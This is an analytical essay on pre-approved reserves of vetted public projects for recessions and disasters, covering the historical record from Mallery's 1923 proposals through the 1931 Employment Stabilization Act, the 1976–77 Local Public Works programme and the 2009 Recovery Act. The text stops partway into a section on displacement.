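# Pre-approved reserves of vetted projects for sudden shocks, and whether they prevent hasty spending

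## What a pre-approved reserve is, and the argument for it

A pre-approved reserve is a stock of projects or measures that an institution vets and authorises before a shock, and releases when a specified event occurs. It can include road repairs for a recession, cash transfers ahead of a flood, or safety measures for an AI emergency. Defenders say it lets an institution spend quickly in a crisis without spending badly.

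A town might keep ten road repairs ready for a recession. Its engineers have finished the drawings, the permits are in place, and the town owns all the land the crews will need. The council has voted to start the work if unemployment rises by a set amount. When the recession comes, the town can go straight to hiring contractors, while a town without such a reserve still has to work out which roads need repair.

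Reserves of this kind exist, but often without the money to build the projects in them. In *Project Shelf Guidance*, Leja (2003), the head of design at California's transport department, told his district directors that their stock of fully designed but unbuilt road projects kept growing, and that projects would come off the shelf when funding improved. A reserve that has to wait for funding is poorly suited to a recession.

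### The six parts

A complete reserve has a list of projects, vetting, legal authority, money, a trigger and a release rule. *Infrastructure Investment as an Automatic Stabilizer* (Haughwout, 2019), by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, sets out a plan with most of these parts. The plan is a useful model because it is so specific.

A pre-approved reserve is a list of projects vetted before a shock arrives. Haughwout wants American states to keep a list of enough transport projects to use five years of federal grants, with the federal government paying for the planning. Without such a list, a town with money starts looking for projects only when the shock arrives, which the reserve is meant to prevent.

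Vetting means checking that a project is useful, feasible, lawful and safe before committing money to it. A check can easily cover only part of this. The Texas transport department (TxDOT), in its *Definitions For Construction Projects*, asks for environmental clearance, permits, cleared land and a complete set of plans, specifications and cost estimates. These items measure readiness, meaning how much remains to be done (design, permits, staff, contracts, money) before a project can start. They don't show whether a road is worth repairing. To check that, Haughwout adds a benefit-cost analysis of every project in the catalogue. Without such a check, a reserve could speed up spending on useless projects.

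Legal authority is the power to sign the contracts without a fresh vote. If the council lacks it, the town has to repeat the whole debate even when the paperwork is perfect, and every opponent gets a second chance to object. A committee appointed by Herbert Hoover was already asking for carefully drafted laws on this point in 1923, according to *Unemployment in the United States*.

The money need not be held in cash, but it should be arranged in advance so that nobody has to look for funds during the crisis. Mallery (1923), in *The Long-Range Planning of Public Works*, expected the strength of a public works reserve to lie mainly in authorised bond issues, finished engineering plans and governments' stated resolve. Some disaster plans lack funding arranged in advance. In Anticipation Hub's list of plans for acting ahead of disasters in 2025, some active plans are entered as $0 because the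 sum depends on whatever resources are available at the time, according to the accompanying *Notes for Tables A1 A2 and A3*.

A trigger is the stated event or reading that permits or requires release. Haughwout's trigger is met when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous twelve months. Without a trigger, somebody has to declare that the crisis has begun, and that person may do it late, or may declare a crisis when there is no recession because an election is near. If a trigger permits release but doesn't require it, somebody can still veto the release.

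The last part of a reserve is the release rule, which sets which projects are started and paid for first, and when to stop. Without one, each member of a town council can argue for projects on his own street. Under Haughwout's plan, a normal year has $2 billion in grants. When unemployment crosses the line, the government brings forward the next four years' money, for a total of $10 billion, and by default it then halves the budget for four years to recoup part of it. Officials first drop any project that cannot spend half its money within a year. They fund the rest in descending order of benefit-cost ratio, and stop when the money runs out or the ratio falls to 2.0, whichever happens first. Any remainder stays in reserve. The 2.0 floor is probably the most important detail in the plan, because it requires officials to leave money unspent in a recession if the good projects have run out.

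Humanitarian agencies divide the same arrangement slightly differently. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF, 2025) lists four components for its frameworks: a trigger, an action plan, financing and learning. Vetting and authority are presumably part of the action plan, whose activities the partners agree on beforehand. Learning, which here means gathering evidence each time, has no counterpart among the six parts above, and a town that expects more than one recession would benefit from adding it.

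### What it is easily confused with

Aid organisations also use a broader term, pre-arranged financing. The Centre for Disaster Protection defines it as money approved before a crisis and guaranteed to a specific implementer once a specific trigger condition is met. This definition does not require a list of projects. Development Initiatives' *Falling short?* counts both money for a plan of specific activities and money for general budget support. Only the plan with specific activities could be a pre-approved reserve. Budget support arrives quickly, but the finance ministry then has to decide how to spend it.

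Rainy-day funds have the same gap, because they are money saved for a bad year with no projects attached. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) put the American states' combined total at $174.2 billion at the end of fiscal 2025, and the median state could run for 47.8 days on its fund. States use these funds to cover budget shortfalls. Many funds have conditions on withdrawal, which vary from state to state, as Walczak and Fritts note in *State Rainy Day Funds and the COVID-19 Crisis*. A rainy-day fund can therefore have money, authority and a trigger, but still leave the decision about what to buy until the bad year.

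| Arrangement | What the institution settles before the shock | What it still has to decide during the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved reserve | Projects, checks, authority, money, trigger, order of release | Whether each file is still current |
| Rainy-day fund | Money, and often the conditions for withdrawing it | What to spend it on |
| Contingency plan without money | Who should do what | Who pays, how much, and often whether to act |
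| Automatic payment, such as unemployment benefit | Who qualifies, and for how much | Very little, since there is no project to choose |
| Physical stockpile | Which goods to hold, and where | Who gets them, and how they travel |
| General emergency power | Who may act, and which ordinary rules they may set aside | What to do with the power |

The categories are less distinct than the table shows. Spending on unemployment benefit rises automatically as people lose their jobs, whereas a road programme, as Haughwout notes, requires someone to determine that a downturn has begun. Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme falls in between. According to the World Bank's Development Impact blog, it has about 400,000 herders on its register. The poorest 100,000 receive cash regularly, and the other 300,000 receive it during droughts. The programme is a reserve with a trigger and a list, but it lists people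 rather than projects, and the vetting consists of making sure the register is accurate.

The same blog describes Mexico's FONDEN, a programme that began after the 1985 earthquake and settled in advance who would pay for rebuilding roads, schools and hospitals. It could not choose the projects in advance, because engineers cannot design repairs to a bridge before an earthquake damages it. A full reserve therefore suits only shocks where people can work out the useful response beforehand. A recession is one such shock, because the potholes that need repair already exist. Where the damage determines the work, an institution can prepare rules, money and contracts, but it has to do part of the vetting afterwards.

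Emergency powers and reserves overlap only in that a government declaration can trigger either. Daniel Clarke of the Centre for Disaster Protection explained to the trade paper Insurance Day that some pre-arranged disaster finance opens when a government makes a declaration, without requiring an instrument reading. But a mayor who opens a reserve can choose only from the ten folders of vetted projects, while a general emergency power would allow almost any choice.

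### Fast spending and hasty spending

Spending is hasty when its quality falls because time pressure reduced the vetting. Speed alone does not make spending hasty, and much of the case for reserves depends on this distinction.

In Bangladesh in 2020, aid money moved quickly after careful preparation. The University of Oxford's *Global response to humanitarian crises could be transformed by better forward planning* describes how flood models predicted severe flooding, which triggered a plan the agencies had already agreed. CERF made its fastest cash allocation up to that time, and the World Food Programme sent money to households by digital transfer before the water peaked. The agencies had debated what to do well before the river rose, so they could act quickly without skipping much deliberation.

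By contrast, an American highway project can spend years under review without anyone pressing the question of whether it is worth its cost. Projects normally go through environmental review, planning and permitting, and states typically have up to four years to commit the federal money. Yet Haughwout cites a 2016 finding by the Congressional Budget Office, the legislature's budget analysts, that state and local governments do not emphasise economic benefits when they decide what to build.

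The word "because" in the definition excludes bad projects that institutions would have approved even without haste. If a calm council with two years to think would have approved the same pointless bypass, a reserve would not have stopped it and might even have got it built sooner. It is hard to prove that haste caused any single bad project, since one would have to know what the missing check would have found. The effect is easier to detect across many projects, by comparing those that institutions approved under pressure with similar ones they approved without it.

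### The argument in five premises

In disaster relief, the best-known statement of the argument is *Dull Disasters?* by the economists Clarke and Dercon (2016). The Financial Protection Forum summarises it this way: if a plan, a quick and evidence-based way of deciding, and the finance are all in place beforehand, the response needs no further political decision. Applied to reserves in general, the argument has five premises.

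1. *Shocks create pressure to spend before checking.* When factories close, voters and ministers want to see money move, and reviews are the obvious thing to cut. But an institution may keep its nerve, or may have laws that forbid the shortcut. It would then spend late, not badly, and a reserve would buy it speed without any gain in quality.

2. *Less checking means worse projects.* This sounds too obvious to need stating. It depends on which checks go. Some reviews catch a bridge that would have cracked, and some mainly produce paper. A town that drops only the paper loses nothing by hurrying.

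3. *The institution can do the checking beforehand, and the results stay valid.* Prices rise and permits expire. In California, Leja's guidance withdrew a project's ready status after twelve months on the shelf, and the checklist for reviving it ran from unit prices to endangered species. If shocks arrive more slowly than files go out of date, the town owns ten folders of history.

4. *The trigger fires at the right time, and the institution then uses the reserve instead of bypassing it.* One way for this to fail is basis risk, the chance that a trigger fires without the harm it stands for, or fails to fire when the harm occurs. The other is political. *Dull Disasters?* has a reviewer, in *Disasters Should Be Dull*, who observes that agencies already make plans and tend to cast them aside once disaster strikes; Clarke and Dercon's own explanation is that politicians "prefer discretion over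 rules". Suppose the mayor opens the ten folders and also pushes through a hurried package of twenty new schemes. The reserve has worked exactly as designed, and the town has its hasty spending anyway.

5. *The reserve costs less than it saves.* The town pays for drawings, renewals and engineers' time every year, and gets the benefit only in a recession. Upkeep is easy to forget. The aid organisation CARE lists training, trigger monitoring and stock management among the maintenance tasks that few financing models cover continuously. The savings may also be smaller than they look because of displacement, which is new money paying for work that the town would have done anyway. Haughwout sees the difficulty: truly good projects are high priorities, so states will tend to build them in ordinary years, and somebody has to keep refilling the catalogue.

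The full argument needs all five premises, and any one can fail while the other four hold. Someone who thought each premise was 80% likely and independent of the others should give the whole argument about a one in three chance of being right (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The real premises are not independent, however, and each can be partly true. Files may stay good for two years but not for six, and a trigger may catch most recessions but miss one.

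The failures also differ in how much harm they do. If the trigger never fires, the town has wasted the money it spent on drafting but still has ten decent plans. Outdated vetting seems harder to measure and more harmful, because the council releases the projects believing somebody has checked them, so nobody checks again.

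## Planned public works: the original argument and the first attempts

American governments used to build most when business was good, because they had money then and could borrow easily. In a depression they cut back along with everyone else. In 1923 Otto Mallery, a member of Pennsylvania's State Industrial Board, argued that they should hold some work back in good years and build it in bad ones. He was writing for a study by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research institute, and a committee of the President's Conference on Unemployment.

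Mallery mainly wanted to create jobs. He said little about whether a reserve would lead to better projects, but he expected it to make them cheaper. In his example, the Lighthouse Service asked for enough money to build three lightships during the boom of 1920. Prices had fallen by the time the money arrived, and the same sum paid for five. Since nobody had planned this saving, the example supports buying in a slump but doesn't show the value of preparing lists of projects in advance.

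### How the plan would work

Mallery suggested that a city first divide its plan by urgency to decide which works could wait. Schools and fire protection would go ahead as soon as the city could pay for them. The works that could wait included civic centres, which tended to be postponed for more pressing work, and boulevards and golf courses, which people had wanted for years but no one had authorised. There were also always left-overs, such as jails in need of renovation. He thought a period of unemployment might finally get these projects started. That makes sense for creating jobs but is a little worrying for quality, because the easiest projects to postpone are often the ones that nobody wanted enough to pay for in a good year.

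Engineers would then draw up the plans and keep them current. Senator Kenyon of Iowa's 1921 bill would have authorised every federal construction agency to do this, so that building could start as soon as Congress voted the money.

Mallery proposed two ways to provide the money. The first was a clause in each federal road appropriation that would hold back perhaps 20% until the President found that a depression existed. States would have to match the reserved money or lose it, which would give their legislatures a reason to set funds aside too. The second was a contingent bond issue, which Congress would authorise in good times but the Treasury would sell only in a depression. He mentioned $100 million to $200 million. Early authorisation mattered because state legislatures met infrequently, and because a city that began the legal steps for a bond issue during a slump might finish them too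 late to help.

The signal for releasing the reserve was the vaguest part of the plan. The President would decide when a depression had arrived, guided by better monthly statistics but no fixed threshold. Mallery's precedent was Pennsylvania, whose governor released a small reserve in March 1922, although Mallery himself dated the start of that depression to 1920. Later bills tried to be more precise. According to Wolman's *The Problem of Control* (1930), a chapter in an NBER book on public works, Senator Jones's 1928 bill would have opened a $150 million reserve once construction contracts had run 10% below their recent average for three months. Congress did not pass the bill.

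### The arithmetic

Mallery used a short series of linked figures to estimate how much unemployment the reserve could offset. In a footnote, he credited the figures to four other researchers.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on public works | $900 million | Estimate from census and contract data |
| Amount held back each year | $300 million | Assumption that one third can wait |
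| Part of that which becomes wages and salaries | $200 million | Estimate of two thirds, counting suppliers' workers |
| Years of saving before a depression | 4 | Rough average from the depressions of 1893 to 1920 |
| Payroll in the full reserve | $800 million | 4 × $200 million |
| Factory wages lost in a year of depression | $2.64 billion | 2.2 million workers × $100 a month × 12 |

A full reserve of $800 million, spent in a single year, would replace about 30% of the $2.64 billion in wages that factory workers lost that year, and none of the wages lost the next year. Mallery admitted that the loss was far larger than any reserve he thought likely.

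The one-third share is the weakest part of the estimate, because Mallery simply assumed it and the result is proportional to it. If only a sixth of public works can wait, the reserve covers 15%. The four years are also less certain than they look. Depressions had begun every six or seven years, but some lasted several years, and Mallery doubted that any board would start saving again in the middle of one.

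He had reasons to think the true effect would be larger. Men employed on public works would spend their wages on goods such as shirts, which would put mill workers back to work. Output in a depression year was only 10 to 20% below output in a boom year, so a fairly small stimulus might matter. Contracts awarded early enough might also prevent some later layoffs. He did not quantify any of these effects, and wrote that only experience could settle the question.

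He also did not work through how quickly building would have to expand. Holding back $300 million a year leaves $600 million of building in the last good year. Releasing the whole $1.2 billion on top of the ordinary $900 million would raise that to $2.1 billion, a three-and-a-half-fold increase within a year. The city planners and engineers whom Mallery consulted thought a city could feasibly double its public work in a bad year. Even doubling could be hard in some trades. In a 1928 letter that Wolman reprinted, the Secretary of War warned that the country had little more river and harbour equipment than it was already using. Doubling the work for a short time would mean buying more equipment, which would then stand idle at heavy cost.

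Other estimates from the period vary so widely that they mostly show how little anyone knew. The British statistician Bowley calculated in 1909 that setting aside 3 to 4% of ordinary spending on public works and services in normal years would have offset the whole wage loss from a decade's depressions. A later study by W. N. Loucks, probably the most useful of the three, examined actual projects in Philadelphia. *Controlled Public Works As A Stabilizing Factor*, by the economist Gayer (1935) and part of a second NBER book on the subject, reports that Loucks found about half of the city's spending on improvements from borrowed money could have moved from one year to another, more than Mallery had assumed. Yet moving it would have given work to only 10 to 15% of the city's jobless in any one year. That figure may be low, because Loucks left out effects on employment outside Philadelphia and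 the effects of other cities' spending on Philadelphia.

### Objections and replies

Critics doubted that much public work could be postponed. Wolman noted that American towns were nearly always behind with schools, hospitals, water supply and sewers. An official who already has too few classrooms will not delay building a school to keep the project in reserve for a depression. Mallery replied that a town in this position has plenty of useful work to bring forward, so it need not postpone anything. Gayer added that towns were behind partly because they had never planned.

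The reply is reasonable, but it undermines the arithmetic, because the $1.2 billion comes entirely from work that governments hold back over four good years. If they hold nothing back, they enter the depression with a long list of needs and no savings, and the plan depends on their ability to borrow the full cost of anything extra they build.

Some economists argued that such borrowing would only displace private activity across the economy, by taking money and workers away from private firms. Gayer answered that in a depression much money lies idle in bank balances, so a government can borrow it without depriving anyone else of funds. He quoted the economist J. M. Clark, who had argued in 1930 that total spending is not fixed and that extra public building would more likely raise private activity than reduce it. Clark later wrote the companion report to Gayer's book, *The Economics of Planned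 Public Works*, for the National Planning Board, a federal advisory body. Gayer said his answer holds only while lenders trust the government, a condition he called fundamental. Wolman worried that if governments withheld $1 billion a year during a boom, they might bring on the slump they were saving for, and he referred readers to Clark on this point.

The political objections did the most damage at the time. When Kenyon's bill reached the Senate floor in February 1922, some senators called depressions acts of God that Congress could not control, and others said that federal works were too small to matter. Mallery also noticed a fear that a president would delay projects in the opposing party's territory. Almost all Democrats voted to exempt rivers, harbours and land reclamation, the kinds of work most common in the South and West. An amendment that gutted the bill then passed by three votes,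 and the Senate sent it back to committee.

Mallery expected trouble in cities where councillors represented wards and competed for improvements, or where rival administrations alternated and each spent whatever its predecessor had saved. He hoped that steady workers who had lost their jobs, and the shopkeepers who depended on them, would reward politicians for waiting. He also put some faith in long-serving public works officials who knew their cities thoroughly.

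Gayer reviewed the state laws in *Planned Public Works As An Agency Of Economic Stabilization* (1935) and found that they had fulfilled almost none of these hopes. California's law was never put into operation, and a court struck down Idaho's. Mallery had written Pennsylvania's law. The legislature gave its emergency fund $40,000 in all, spent the money in the depression of 1920–22 and abolished the scheme in 1923. Mallery said he had lost confidence in it because legislators scrambling for money had a "strong indisposition to lay aside funds" for later. The section "What a reserve costs and when it is worth it" returns to this political obstacle.

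### Whether improvised works were bad because of haste

Advocates of planning could point to a long record of waste in works that towns had improvised for the unemployed. Wolman quoted the historians Sidney and Beatrice Webb, who wrote that every such job in English towns between 1886 and 1909 took longer than expected and cost more than it was worth.

But the Webbs were describing relief works, which were meant to occupy people. The towns hired whoever was out of work, often for a few days at a time, and went back to sweeping roads by hand when horses or steam machines could have done it. Good drawings would not have fixed these problems. American cities that expanded their works at short notice on ordinary commercial terms reported much better results. More than a hundred did so in 1914, mostly at the usual hours and wages, and according to Mallery, many of the officials in charge said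 the men had worked at full efficiency. Baltimore greatly expanded its works in 1921 using its regular crews, and did them as economically as before. Officials may overstate the success of their own projects. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the waste came from who did the work and how, and less from skipped checks.

### The Employment Stabilization Act of 1931

After the crash of 1929, Congress finally passed a planning law, proposed by Senator Wagner of New York. According to Gayer, it created a Federal Employment Stabilization Board of four cabinet secretaries with a permanent staff. The board watched business conditions and reported to the President when a depression existed or seemed likely within six months, nationally or in a substantial part of the country. The President would then send Congress the report with an estimate of the money needed.

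U.S. Congress (1931) enacted the planning section as section 8. Each federal construction agency had to prepare a six-year plan that assigned projects to particular years, and revise and extend it annually. Each also had to prepare a programme for expanding its work promptly at any time, with arrangements for acquiring sites and detailed construction plans at least a year ahead, unless the board judged this impracticable. Congress "requested" that the President consider employment and business activity before recommending each year's construction budget. A separate section dealt with speeding up construction in an emergency.

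Section 8 provided for planning projects but did not authorise any. A report from the board did not release money either, since Congress still had to vote the emergency funds. Under an earlier House bill, printed in *Unemployment in the United States*, Congress would have authorised more river, harbour and public building projects each year than it paid for, so that approved work was waiting when emergency money arrived. The Secretary of Agriculture could also have approved road projects before Congress had voted any money for them. Section 8 as enacted kept the provision for detailed drawings but not the surplus of approved projects.

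The Act also called for little vetting. Agencies had to estimate the cost of land, construction, operation and repairs, but section 8 did not require them to estimate a project's value. The Act gave the government a list of projects and a warning system, but authorizing and funding the projects still needed a new vote in the middle of the crisis.

Hoover (1931), in *Statement on the Employment Stabilization Act of 1931*, said the act was "not a cure for business depression" and that it gave wider authority to methods his administration had already followed for 14 months. He signed it on 10 February 1931, when the depression was well under way, so the first six-year plans came too late to prepare for it. Hoover (1931), in *The President's News Conference*, told reporters the same day that such proposals "are not welcome in times of prosperity", which is probably why the act came so late.

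### What the Depression proved about planning

During the Depression, total public works spending dropped to little more than half its earlier level within about three years, because state and local spending fell by more than federal spending rose. Gayer (1935), in *The Development Of A Planned Public Works Policy*, argued that this did not count against planned public works. The government had improvised almost overnight, he wrote, without advance plans or "credit reserves". He concluded that long-range planning and budgeting were indispensable, and that the Depression had shown what adequate preparation might accomplish.

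A credit reserve is borrowing power that a government deliberately leaves unused. Mallery later proposed creating one by lowering each city's debt limit by half a percentage point in normal times and letting it rise by a full point when the governor declared an unemployment emergency. A Massachusetts bill of 1930 would have allowed towns to borrow an extra half per cent of the value of their property if the governor authorized it. The bill would have made the bonds void unless work was to start within six months, to stop towns from using the emergency as an excuse to borrow.

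Gayer's first conclusion has decent support, but plans and credit failed at different times. In early 1930 the improvising went quite well. Wolman reported that contracts for public works and utilities in the first four months of the year were 30% higher than a year before, while contracts for all other building fell by 27%. The Treasury hired more architects and the Justice Department cleared land titles faster. Some of these projects already had plans, but all of this happened before the 1931 Act. Local finance failed afterwards. Many states could not raise enough from taxes, and high interest rates or heavy existing debts prevented them from borrowing, so finished plans would not have helped them.

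The position reversed in 1933, when the new Public Works Administration (PWA) could draw on up to $3.3 billion. Within six months officials had allotted the whole fund, at least tentatively. Yet construction spending barely rose in the second half of that year, and the government turned to more direct ways of getting money to people. Gayer wrote that the difficulty of spending such sums quickly without waste or graft, when nobody had planned ahead, came to dominate the whole programme. This is much better evidence that a lack of plans causes delay, although cautious administrators could also have slowed the work.

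His second conclusion does not follow. Unplanned public works could have failed because they lacked planning, or because public works are too slow or too small to do the job even when planned. Distinguishing these explanations requires cases where the plans were ready. Gayer did calculate that if state and local governments had expanded their building as much as the federal government did, the dollar value of all American construction would have stayed almost constant from 1928 to 1932. But this assumes that they could have borrowed the money, and they could not.

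Mallery had described a small test of this kind twelve years earlier, without treating it as one. The Reclamation Service, the federal irrigation agency, made its engineering plans long in advance. In the depression year of 1921, leases on oil and mineral lands also gave it a larger construction fund than its average over the previous ten years. Yet it spent less than half of the fund, and less on construction than in an average year. Mallery blamed slow-moving opinion in Congress and the departments, the lack of a deliberate policy, and opposition from farm organisations, which apparently feared that new farmland would lower the price of existing farms. This is only one agency in one year, but it suggests that a reserve can have plans and money ready and still fail because nobody is required to use them.

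Britain could have provided a larger test. Its Development Commission set aside a reserve early in 1914 and drew on some of it when war broke out. The government had arranged another $10 million of road work in case of unemployment, but never used it because the war soon made jobs plentiful. *Public Works*, an engineering paper, best summed up the evidence available by the mid-1930s when it said that the principle had not yet had a fair trial. The programmes from 1944 onward, covered in "Whether ready-to-build public works started on time", were better tests.

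### The National Resources Planning Board

After the PWA took over some of the Stabilization Board's work, President Roosevelt reduced the board to an office in the Commerce Department. The office received its last appropriation in 1934. The duty to prepare a six-year programme passed through a series of planning bodies and in 1939 reached the new National Resources Planning Board in the Executive Office of the President.

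An executive order of September 1939 required this board to list public works in order of importance, judged by the greatest good to the greatest number of people, the emergency necessities of the nation, and the nation's social, economic and cultural advancement. In June 1940 another order required every federal construction agency to submit its six-year programme to the board and the Bureau of the Budget.

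These standards concern whether a project is worth having, which the planning section of the 1931 Act had ignored. But the order did not say how to weigh them against each other, so two honest officials could easily rank a dam and a hospital differently. None of the three standards concerned readiness, so a project without a single finished drawing could rank far above one that crews could start the next week. A high rank also did not provide any money for a project.

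Congress abolished the board effective 31 August 1943, barred the transfer of its functions to any other agency and sent its records to the national archives. A note in the U.S. Code (2006) records these provisions and treats the 1931 Act as obsolete from that date. However, the abolishing law did not mention the 1931 Act, and in October 1943 Roosevelt relied partly on that Act when he ordered the agencies to keep preparing six-year programmes, this time for the Bureau of the Budget.

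The bureau's director told Congress that his job was to make sure the agencies' estimates rested on a thought-out programme and did not conflict with each other. He described sensible budgeting, but did not mention holding work back for a depression or releasing it when one came. The lists had outlived the board, though by then they barely functioned as a reserve.

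## Whether ready-to-build public works started on time

In June 1980, with the American economy in recession again, Congress was debating a standby law for public works. A House bill would have authorised $2 billion of local projects in advance, with high unemployment as the trigger. D. K. Patton, a New York property executive, told a congressional hearing that such a law was like a fire extinguisher, because it would not require anyone to spend but would be ready when needed. *Public Works as a Countercyclical Tool* (1980), the Joint Economic Committee's record of the hearing, also contains the most detailed official case against his position.

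That case came from James McIntyre, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. He wrote to the committee's chairman that past public works had been so slow that their stimulus arrived during the next upturn, when it mostly pushed up local prices. He also doubted that anyone could trigger a programme at the start of a recession or steer it to the right towns. Two senators on the budget committee added that, on forecasts at the time, the trigger would be met within months, so passing the standby law would in effect approve the spending.

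The evidence partly supported both sides. Congress caused much of the delay in earlier programmes, and a standing law would have removed that part. But construction is slow even when the paperwork is finished.

### Laws that came after the recession

In October 1944 Congress authorised the first programme, which advanced federal money to states and towns to design public works before the war ended. A town repaid the advance when it started building, and the law promised no money for construction. The slump that planners feared did not follow the war, and the lending authority lapsed in 1947, before the recession of 1948–49, so the programme provides little evidence on whether a stock of plans helps in a recession. Even so, Maisel (1957) reported that studies of spending in slumps had led economists to give public works less importance, because forecasting, administration and timing were all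 difficult.

President Kennedy wanted something closer to a reserve. According to Jacobs and Savage of the University of Virginia, his $2.5 billion bill would have let the president alone decide where and when to spend the money. The Senate held hearings on a Standby Public Works Act in April 1962, but the Public Works Acceleration Act, which Congress passed that September, created a single programme for immediate use. It provided $852 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Countercyclical Job Creation Programs* (2010). Outside the areas already on a federal redevelopment list, a town qualified only if its unemployment had been above 6% for at least nine of the previous twelve months, so it could not apply until it had been in trouble for most of a year.

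The table sets the main programmes against the dates of the recessions they were meant to fight, using the NBER's standard dating.

| Programme | Recession | Law passed | Gap from the recession's end | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated Public Works | April 1960 to February 1961 | September 1962 | 19 months after | Critics noted that projects finished well after the recession |
| Local Public Works, round one | November 1973 to March 1975 | July 1976 | 16 months after | 34% paid out after one year, 81% after two |
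| Local Public Works, round two | The same | May 1977 | 26 months after | 24% paid out after one year, 81% after two |
| Emergency Jobs Act | July 1981 to November 1982 | March 1983 | 4 months after | Auditors found that money and jobs came slowly |
| Recovery Act | December 2007 to June 2009 | February 2009 | 4 months before | States had a year to commit the highway money |

Only the Recovery Act was passed during the recession it was meant to address, 14 months after that recession began. The record supports Patton on this point. A law already in place, with a working trigger, could have saved a year or more in every case.

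In the 1983 Act, Congress tried to avoid start-up delays by putting about $9 billion into 77 existing programmes that already had staff and procedures. The Congressional Research Service reports that the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that the Act had not produced spending and jobs quickly. Even with staff in place, agencies can take a long time to choose projects and award contracts.

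### How fast ready projects moved

The Local Public Works programme of 1976–77 is the best test of readiness because the law required construction to begin within 90 days of approval. The Economic Development Administration, a Commerce Department agency, paid the whole cost of the local projects. Robert Hall, the assistant secretary in charge, told the 1980 hearing that nearly all of them had met the deadline. In the second round, his staff approved 8,554 projects in 71 days.

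The same agency's ordinary projects moved much more slowly. According to GAO's *Changes Proposed for the Funding of Public Works Projects* (1977), 54% of those the agency approved between 1966 and 1975 took more than a year to start construction, and 20 projects had still not started after more than five years. The ordinary projects may have been harder, so the gap probably overstates how much time readiness saves. Even so, it is large enough to suggest that finished designs and a firm deadline make work start sooner.

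The rest of the timetable was less impressive. Congress authorised the first round on 22 July 1976 but did not vote the money until 1 October, according to the court in *Associated General Contractors v. Secretary of Commerce*, a lawsuit over the programme. The agency announced its first grants on 27 December, and building jobs began in January. GAO's *Review of Projects Funded under the Local Public Works Program* (1978) examined 146 projects in Florida and Pennsylvania and concluded that the act had not created instant work. It found a lag of about five to seven months, even though the agency had moved fast.

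Breaking ground is also a weak measure of speed, because a contractor can start digging by the deadline and then take two years to finish the building. Combined spending from the two rounds peaked in the second quarter of 1978, three years after the recession ended. By the time the programme was creating jobs, unemployment among construction workers had fallen from nearly 20% to about 10%, and only 13% of the people hired had been out of work immediately beforehand. Hall argued that the delay should be measured from when Congress passes the law and provides the money. That is fair to his staff, but it leaves out the time that workers who were already unemployed in 1975 spent waiting for Congress to act.

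### What a perfect trigger would have changed

OMB's staff tried to separate delays in Congress from delays in construction. Their 1979 study, which McIntyre enclosed with his letter, modelled a $6 billion standby programme with the same mix of projects as Local Public Works. They generously assumed that the programme would be triggered on the first day of the recession, every project would start construction exactly 90 days later, every region would follow the national economy, and crews would finish in 10% less time than usual.

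Even then, most of the money was spent late. The average post-war recession had lasted 11.8 months. In the model, about 15% of the money had been spent and fewer than 8% of the projects had been completed nine months after the recession began. Fifteen months after construction started, less than 47% of the money had been spent. About 30% of projects took more than two years to build, and over 78% of construction took place during the recovery. The two budget senators cited a similar estimate, that only 18% of spending would occur during an average downturn.

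This is the strongest evidence on record against a reserve of public works, because planning can't remove the problem. But the result depends heavily on what counts as late. As Hall pointed out at the hearing, economists date the end of a recession from when the economy stops shrinking, and unemployment usually stays high for longer. Spending in the first year of a weak recovery could still put people to work. The 2007–09 recession also lasted 18 months, which would have given the projects more time.

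Smaller projects also finished sooner. In OMB's data, about half of the projects costing up to $250,000 were complete within a year, compared with 4.1% of those costing between $1 million and $3 million. A town that filled its reserve with resurfacing and small repairs would therefore finish its projects much sooner than one that planned a new courthouse. The staff worried that a cap on project size would push towns towards useless work, a concern discussed in "Whether haste makes spending worse".

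### "Shovel-ready" in 2009

During the debate over the Recovery Act, "shovel-ready" was the popular term for projects that could begin almost at once. President Obama signed the Act on 17 February 2009, and it included about $27.5 billion for highways. In practice, "shovel-ready" meant that a state could commit money to a project before the Act's deadlines. Each state had to commit half of the highway money it controlled within 120 days of receiving its share, and all of it within a year, or lose the remainder to other states.

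The federal government commits money, or "obligates" it, when it approves a project and agrees to repay its costs. The state may still have to advertise the work, choose a contractor and wait for the contractor to hire, so a project could satisfy the Act before construction began. AGC (2010), the trade association of building contractors, warned that the lag between commitment and construction would make the stimulus look ineffective.

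Thousands of public works projects in 1977 started within 90 days, but nobody has shown that there is a large stock of projects that can also spend most of their money within a year. Obama went a little too far when he said in an October 2010 interview that there was no such thing as a shovel-ready project in public works. So did researchers at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute critical of the stimulus, who suggested that its supporters had simply assumed such projects existed.

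Job estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. A House committee counted nearly 350,000 direct jobs on transport and infrastructure projects in the first year, according to the trade magazine Equipment World. Such a count includes people who would have been working on another site anyway. Garin (2019), in *Putting America to work, where?*, used detailed data on where the highway money went and found that it affected construction employment in the counties that received it. This is better evidence because it compares places that received more money with similar places that received less.

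Effects on employment as a whole are harder to find. *Stimulus-Funded Road Projects' Effect On Unemployment* (Dawid, 2010) summarised a January 2010 Associated Press analysis that found no effect of road and bridge spending on local unemployment. This does not contradict Garin, because road builders are a small part of a county's workforce, and a real increase in their number can be too small to detect in the total. *The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* (Conley and Dupor, 2012) estimated the effect of the Act's spending as a whole, using highway funds as one of its main ways to isolate the causal effect. Its 90% range for state and local government jobs was a gain of 156,000 to 563,000. For private jobs, the range ran from a loss of 182,000 to a gain of 1.095 million, which is too wide to show whether there was a gain.

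The roads themselves may not have benefited much either. AGC cited census figures showing that public spending on highways rose by $4.7 billion in the year to November 2009, less than the amount spent on Recovery Act projects. The two figures differ in timing and coverage, so nobody can subtract one from the other exactly. AGC's explanation was that states were cutting their own construction because tax receipts had fallen. Some of those cuts would have happened without the Act, and some may have happened because federal money made them painless. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis later published an article with a blunt title, *So, Why Didn't the 2009 Recovery Act Improve the Nation's Highways and Bridges?*

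### Displacement, in numbers

How much a grant displaces local spending depends on what the town does with the money it frees up. Suppose the federal government gives a town $1 million to repair a road that the town was about to repair with its own money. The town now has $1 million to spare. If it repairs a different road, total road spending rises by the full grant. If it cuts taxes or adds to its savings, road spending does not rise, and displacement is 100%.

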